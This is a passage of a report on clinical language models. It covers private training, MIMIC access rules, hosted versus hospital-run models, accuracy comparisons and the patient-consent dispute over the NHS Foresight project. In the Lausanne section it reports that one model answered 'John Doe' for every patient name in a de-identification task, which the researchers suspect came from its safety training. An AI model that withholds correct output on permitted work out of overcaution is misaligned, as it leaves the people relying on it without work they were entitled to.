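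Private fine-tuning reduces performance less on some tasks. *PrivMedChat* (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical conversations and measured perplexity, where lower is better. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it from 37.3 to 19.9, and private fine-tuning to between 24.3 and 25.3, so the private models kept roughly 70% to 75% of the improvement. Predicting everyday medical conversation may depend less on rare details than assigning diagnosis codes does. On a separate set of research questions, the private models tended to give the most common answer, which suggests they lost some finer distinctions.

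Private pretraining from scratch has even greater drawbacks. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling*. Google Research's *VaultGemma* explains that the noise added for privacy makes training less stable and requires much more computing.

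The privacy guarantee for medical records also depends on what counts as one record. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of training text. A patient's history can fill many sequences, and copy-forward can put the same diagnosis in all of them. If the guarantee covers one note, it weakens to k × ε for a patient with k notes. Patients in the American Family Cohort study had 14 notes on average, so an ε of 2 per note would become 28 for the average patient, which guarantees practically nothing. Developers can instead treat all of a patient's notes as one record, but they then need more noise for the same ε, which lowers accuracy further.

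### Restricting access to the model

The simplest remedy is to keep the model inside the hospital, which does not reduce its accuracy. Even after failing to extract much from BERT, Lehman and colleagues advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes. Hellmich (2026) reports that the team that ran the 2026 study of diagnostic models also wants strict access controls and, before any release, a check of the risk to individual patients.

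Insiders remain a risk even when access is restricted. A billing clerk may need to know when a patient came in but have no right to read the notes. If the clerk can use a model trained on those notes, the appointment details may be enough to learn what the notes contain. A hospital would therefore need to control access to the model as strictly as access to the records, and log its use. The main drawback is that other hospitals would be unable to obtain the model, including small ones, which might gain most from a model like Lang1.

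## Who may process the notes: MIMIC's terms of use and hospital-run models

The rules on who may use clinical notes determine which models researchers can test, and on whose patients. MedLingo, ACE-ICD and several of BRIDGE's tasks all use notes from MIMIC, because few other collections are open to outsiders. MIMIC's terms favour models that run on a researcher's own computers. A hospital that wants to use a model on current patients must also choose between a company's servers and its own. The evidence on how much performance it loses by running models locally looks contradictory. In September 2026, a Swiss hospital found small local models inadequate for most of the tasks it tried, but two months later a comparison of 46 models found that large open models were as good as commercial ones at identifying patients' illnesses.

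### What MIMIC holds and how researchers get it

The notes in MIMIC-IV come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes 331,794 discharge summaries for 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. The collection has no nursing notes or daily progress notes, so researchers who need those still use the older MIMIC-III. The records date from 2008 to 2019 and predate ambient AI scribes.

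Software replaced each identifying detail on HIPAA's checklist with three underscores, so a missing name, town and date all look the same. It combined written rules with a neural network and removed whatever either one flagged. In earlier tests, this approach caught 99.9% of the identifiers in radiology reports, and people who checked a selection of discharge summaries found no identifiers left in them.

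PhysioNet, a repository run from MIT, distributes the notes. An applicant must take a course on research with human data, give a reference and sign a data use agreement. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of significant delays in reviewing applications because of staffing changes. The licence forbids users to share access, try to identify a patient or an institution, or use the data for anything but scientific research. Users must also report any identifying details they find and publish the code behind their papers.

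The restrictions also apply to models. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat any model derived from the notes as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement. This is a sensible precaution, given how much a model can memorise. It also means a hospital can't simply download such a model and use it in practice, because the licence covers only research.

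### Sending MIMIC notes to a hosted model

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so using it means sending the company the text. According to PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), the data use agreement prohibits sharing access with third parties, including through an API (a connection that lets one program send text to another). Under the same notice, if researchers use a cloud service, the provider must not keep the notes, train on them or let its staff read them. PhysioNet doesn't explain how these conditions fit with the ban. Presumably it doesn't count a service as a third party with access if the service keeps nothing and shows the text to nobody.

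An earlier notice, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), contained the same ban but suggested using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through its cloud platform, or Anthropic's Claude. The 2025 notice recommends no service and warns that even a provider promising "zero data retention" may log or cache text internally. It tells researchers to avoid any service whose practices they cannot fully verify. Few academics can inspect a cloud company's logs, so cautious researchers will follow PhysioNet's main recommendation and run the model locally.

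Some MIMIC research still uses hosted models. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 6,900 questions about 702 hospital admissions, such as whether a patient would later need dialysis, and to find the answers in later notes. They state that every provider they used complied with the data rules. After fine-tuning on these questions, an open model with 120 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.799, about the same as GPT-5's 0.795. But the agreement does not allow them to print patients' text, so the only worked example in their paper is invented. Readers therefore cannot use the paper to check whether Gemini labelled the outcomes correctly.

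### Shared notes from one hospital, private notes from the rest

MIMIC has made one Boston hospital the standard source of clinical English. Even the German medical language model described in *The word and the way* has 330,485 of the hospital's discharge summaries in its training collection. A model can do well on these notes and still be unfamiliar with another hospital's templates. Lang1 scored lower in Boston than in New York, which suggests that results from elsewhere may not hold in Boston either.

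Researchers who avoid MIMIC usually work with notes from their own hospital, which nobody else can see. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 studies published between January 2014 and March 2024. Of these, 161 (71%) took all their documents from one institution, 62 used several institutions in one country, and none combined documents from different countries. Only 28 studies used a public collection or published their own, while 128 did not state whether anyone else could obtain the data. Researchers mentioned restricted access to notes more often than any other difficulty.

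Poor description makes the studies even harder to compare. Two-thirds did not clearly specify the type of note, and nearly half gave no information about the patients. So if a second hospital gets a worse result, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the writing, the patients or the program. Most of these studies used older methods that need many hand-labelled examples for training. Large language models need far fewer, but researchers still need labelled notes to test them.

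### Whether a model has already trained on the test notes

A test is contaminated if its contents were in the model's training data. Most developers of leading models do not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check it for MIMIC notes. The licence forbids sharing the notes, but thousands of people have had copies, and a careless upload to a public website could put excerpts into later training data. Some developers, including MeLLaMA's, have used the notes openly and with permission.

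Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model trained on the test notes, but they can never prove that it didn't. A model that completes a test note word for word from its opening lines has almost certainly trained on that note, but one that fails to may still have trained on it without memorising the wording. The BRIDGE team's check has this limitation.

How much a leak helps a model also depends on what leaked. A model that trained on a test's questions and answers could repeat the answers, while one that trained only on the notes would have a smaller advantage, such as familiarity with the hospital's abbreviations. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, the source of the 46-model comparison, acknowledge that some models may have trained on the 200 MIMIC discharge notes in their test. But they wrote new labels for those notes, which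 no model could have learned in advance, and included 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that had never been public. Their conclusions about which kinds of open model did better did not change when they took the source of the notes into account. This makes the ranking more credible, but it can't show whether the MIMIC scores were too high, because admission notes and discharge notes differ in difficulty.

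Private notes are the safest test material, but outsiders cannot repeat the test. A partial solution is to run the models where the notes are kept. In Calgary, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, ran several open models in a secure environment on the records of 10,659 hospital patients and checked the results against an existing chart review. If other hospitals tested the same models this way, readers could compare results without anyone releasing a note. However, hospitals can only do this with models they can download, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones.

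### Two routes to live records

MIMIC's terms do not apply to a hospital's use of its own patients' notes. In the United States, a hospital may send identifiable notes to an outside company if the company signs a business associate agreement, which HIPAA requires of contractors that handle PHI. The agreement limits what the company may do with the notes and requires it to protect them and report breaches. It does not automatically prevent the company from storing text temporarily, so the hospital also has to check the terms on storage and training.

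A hospital with such a contract can send a named patient's notes to a hosted model, yet a researcher may be unable to send the same model a de-identified MIMIC note. HIPAA no longer restricts that note, but the agreement the researcher signed does.

Staff cannot tell from a product's name whether they may use it with patient data. Columbia University's *Attestation Language* allows staff to enter PHI into tools on an approved list, including the university's own version of GPT, but users of the ChatGPT service at Mount Sinai's medical school must agree not to enter PHI. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes three hospitals in Taiwan that chose a "HIPAA-compliant" version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. HIPAA is a US law that does not govern Taiwanese hospitals, so the label describes the product's safeguards but does not settle whether using it there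 is legal.

The second route is to run an open model inside the hospital. No outside company then receives the notes, but the hospital has to buy the hardware, maintain the software and control which staff can use the model.

### A hospital-run model in Brussels

The best-documented example of a hospital-run model comes from Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant there that runs Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, on a server in the hospital's own network. Clinicians open the assistant from a patient's record, and it can retrieve only what they already have permission to see.

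For each question, the software gives the model coded facts such as allergies and medicines, along with up to 20 of the hospital's documents. It stops adding documents at 50,000 characters, or about 8,000 words. It can also fetch the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and scan reports from other providers in Brussels. A patient with a long illness will have more text than this, so the assistant can miss facts that the software never passed to the model.

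After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, an average of 14 or 15 each. Just over half (561) used it at least once a week after their first try. Most conversations contained a single question. During the pilot, the most common requests were for summaries and particular facts from the record.

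These figures do not measure accuracy. Griot and colleagues did not measure clinical outcomes or time saved, because they wanted to find out whether staff would use the assistant at all. A clinician may keep using a tool that is often wrong because checking its answers takes less time than searching the record, or because the clinician does not notice its errors, especially omissions.

The pilot produced too few ratings to fill the gap. Physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. The most common reason for a negative rating was that the answer left something out. In one case, an indexing fault caused the assistant to miss pathology results. The ratings also did not always reflect whether an answer was correct. One physician approved an answer while commenting that it misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. Another marked a statement as invented when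 it said that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but not written in the record.

Hospitals elsewhere have published even less about accuracy. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals in mid-2025. They found 58 deployments of DeepSeek's open models in 48 hospitals, most often to help with diagnosis. Thirteen of the 58 announcements gave test results, and none explained how the hospital had obtained them. The hospitals may have done more testing than they announced, but outsiders cannot judge it. At a German university hospital, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed users of a local model, which again measures opinion rather than accuracy.

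### What it costs to stay local

The Brussels server cost $400,000 and can answer about two requests a second. The assistant received an average of 127 messages a day, which the server could answer in about a minute. The hospital bought far more capacity than the assistant needs, partly because it also uses the server for medical coding and research. But a large model needs expensive hardware even for one user, because all its parameters have to fit in fast memory. In the compact format that Saint-Luc uses, Qwen3-235B takes up about 235 gigabytes. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model for many of the same tasks on equipment costing less than $50,000.

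The loss in accuracy depends on how small the model has to be. Mukherjee and colleagues asked their 46 models whether each of 380 patients had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or liver disease. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 75.6 | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B (open) | 68.5 | 76.7 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (commercial) | 66.7 | 78.8 | 72.2 |
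| GPT-4o (commercial) | 64.4 | 78.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (open) | 56.8 | 80.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 75.9 | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (open) | 89.5 | 20.1 | 32.8 |

The best open models matched the commercial ones in F1 but made different errors. Llama 3.3 70B missed fewer conditions than GPT-4o but reported more that the patient did not have. A hospital screening for possible trial participants might prefer Llama, since staff will check each candidate anyway. The smallest models mostly reported too many conditions. Martin and colleagues found the same pattern in Calgary, where Llama 3.2 3B caught 97% of the conditions, but only about 40% of those it reported were correct.

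An F1 of about 72 is not high, though some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A medical student labelled one set of notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the other, and no two people independently labelled the same note. The study shows that open models had caught up with the commercial models of 2024, but not how they compare with commercial models from late 2026.

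Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters zero-shot on French records at Lausanne University Hospital. The hospital could not send patient data to outside services, and its three older graphics cards had a total of 72 gigabytes of memory. The cards did not support the usual two-byte number format, so a model with 24 billion parameters needed about 96 gigabytes and had to run partly from slower memory.

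The models did well at simple retrieval. Researchers planted two sentences far apart in discharge letters, one naming a dinosaur and one giving its colour, and the best models nearly always reported the colour correctly. Three of the six models also translated letters into English to clinicians' satisfaction, but one medically trained model invented information in 11 of 20 translations. On the harder task of suggesting diagnoses and treatments for ten neurology cases, no model satisfied the clinicians.

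Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it easier to see why their conclusions differ. All scores below are F1 percentages.

| Task | Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Best open language model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from two planted sentences | French | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Decide whether a patient has each of 29 conditions | English | 63.4 | 72.5 |
| Find immune-related side effects of cancer treatment | French | 21 | 35 |
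| Find identifying details | French | 20 | 34 |

The last two scores weight rare and common categories equally, so they are not strictly comparable with the second. Even so, the same model's performance ranged from nearly perfect to almost useless. Mukherjee and colleagues asked about one condition at a time and needed only a yes or no. Listing side effects requires a model to find every event and presumably also judge whether the cancer treatment caused it. Language may have added to the difficulty, but a general inability to read French does not explain the result, because the planted sentences and the letters around them were also in French.

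The two studies also had different aims. Mukherjee and colleagues compared open models with commercial ones, which could have tied even if both were too inaccurate to use. Xu and colleagues asked whether the models were good enough for a hospital. They did not compare them with a commercial model, so their results do not show how much accuracy Lausanne lost by keeping its data in-house. A hosted model might have failed some of these tasks too.

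The Lausanne results show that a local system can be accurate. A small RoBERTa model, which the hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 of its own labelled documents, scored 94 at finding identifying details, compared with 34 for the best language models. A plain average of the seven published categories gives a slightly narrower gap, about 90 to 39. Five of the six language models scored zero on names, and one of them answered "John Doe" every time. Xu and colleagues suspect that its safety training caused this. Burkin's workstation system, which combines a newer language model with trained and rule-based tools, also found nearly all the identifiers in its test.

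Fine-tuning can also make a mid-sized local model perform about as well as a commercial one. In the study of Japanese primary care notes, Yoshihara and colleagues fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 500 notes and reached an F1 of 0.906 at extracting information about infections and vaccinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.875, a difference that could be due to chance. A fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.084 lower than the larger one. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 commercial and open systems on German diagnosis lists and found substantial agreement with human experts for both kinds.

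A hospital that keeps its notes on site probably loses little accuracy on a narrow task with labelled examples, provided that it can run a model of about 30 billion parameters or train a small one for the task. The loss is harder to estimate for open-ended work such as summaries and diagnosis. In the October 2026 negation test, one of the few comparisons of recent models, the open Gemma 4 31B fell behind GPT-5.3 Chat mainly on telegraphic phrases.

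### Whether anyone asked the patients

Keeping notes secure is separate from asking patients for permission, since a hospital can keep its records offline and still use them in ways patients would object to. The ethics board at Beth Israel Deaconess waived informed consent for MIMIC, and Mukherjee and colleagues also had a waiver. American boards can grant a waiver when a study poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without it. In Lausanne, Xu and colleagues used only the records of patients who had given general consent to research.

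Foresight, a model from University College London and King's College London, shows how a project with strong security can still have problems over permission. It learns from sequences of medical events to predict what will happen to a patient next. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the model was trained on more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from the de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records were coded and included no clinical notes. The data and the model stayed inside an NHS computing environment, and the companies that supplied the computing power, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, could not see either.

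The data included records from general practitioners (GPs) that the NHS had collected for research on Covid-19. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that anyone was training an AI model on these records, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Their joint committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. It also asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

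NHS England paused the Foresight project in June 2025. Its page on the project, last edited on 14 July 2025, lists the research as "currently paused", and it is unclear whether work has resumed.

The researchers argue for using everyone's records because a model learns little about patients who are missing from its data. In a statement that Medical Device Network reproduced, Chris Tomlinson, who led the study, said that national data represents minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often excludes. If researchers had to ask each person for consent, those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused or never replied, and the model might serve the second group worse. Researchers also could not ask everyone, because many patients in a hospital's older records have died or moved. Wide use also has some public support. Besides the British citizens' jury on sharing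 notes, Johnson and colleagues cite a review of British and Irish research in which people were broadly willing to share their data.

One argument for asking patients is that general goodwill is not agreement to a particular use. Someone who accepted the sharing of GP records in a pandemic may feel differently about training an AI model on them. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that patients need to trust that nobody is using their data beyond what they have permitted. Patients who lose that trust may tell their doctors less, which would harm their care and make the records less useful for research. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is also difficult, so a late objection may have little effect.

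If patients have a right only to protection from exposure, a secure environment largely satisfies it, but not completely. According to ZME Science, Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged that nobody could be completely certain that a person in such rich data was unidentifiable. Even perfect security would not be enough if patients also have a right to decide what their records are used for, because it doesn't give them that choice.

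The doctors complained that NHS England had used the data for a new purpose without telling them, and this objection did not depend on which side was right in that argument. Telling GPs and the public in advance and letting people opt out would have been much easier than getting consent from 57 million people. It would also have kept most records in the data, unless a great many people had opted out.

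Doctors and the government have continued to disagree about access. In November 2025, according to Mediformatica, the health department was planning to open the pandemic GP data to research on other subjects, under the title "GP Data for Consented Research". *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the BMA encouraged GPs to stop sharing patient data outside their practices. That dispute was about GPs' contracts, not AI, but it shows that researchers' access can depend on relations between doctors and the government as well as on patients' wishes.

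The Foresight team hopes to add clinicians' notes to the model later. Notes would give it much more information than codes do, but they are harder to de-identify and contain things patients told a doctor in confidence.
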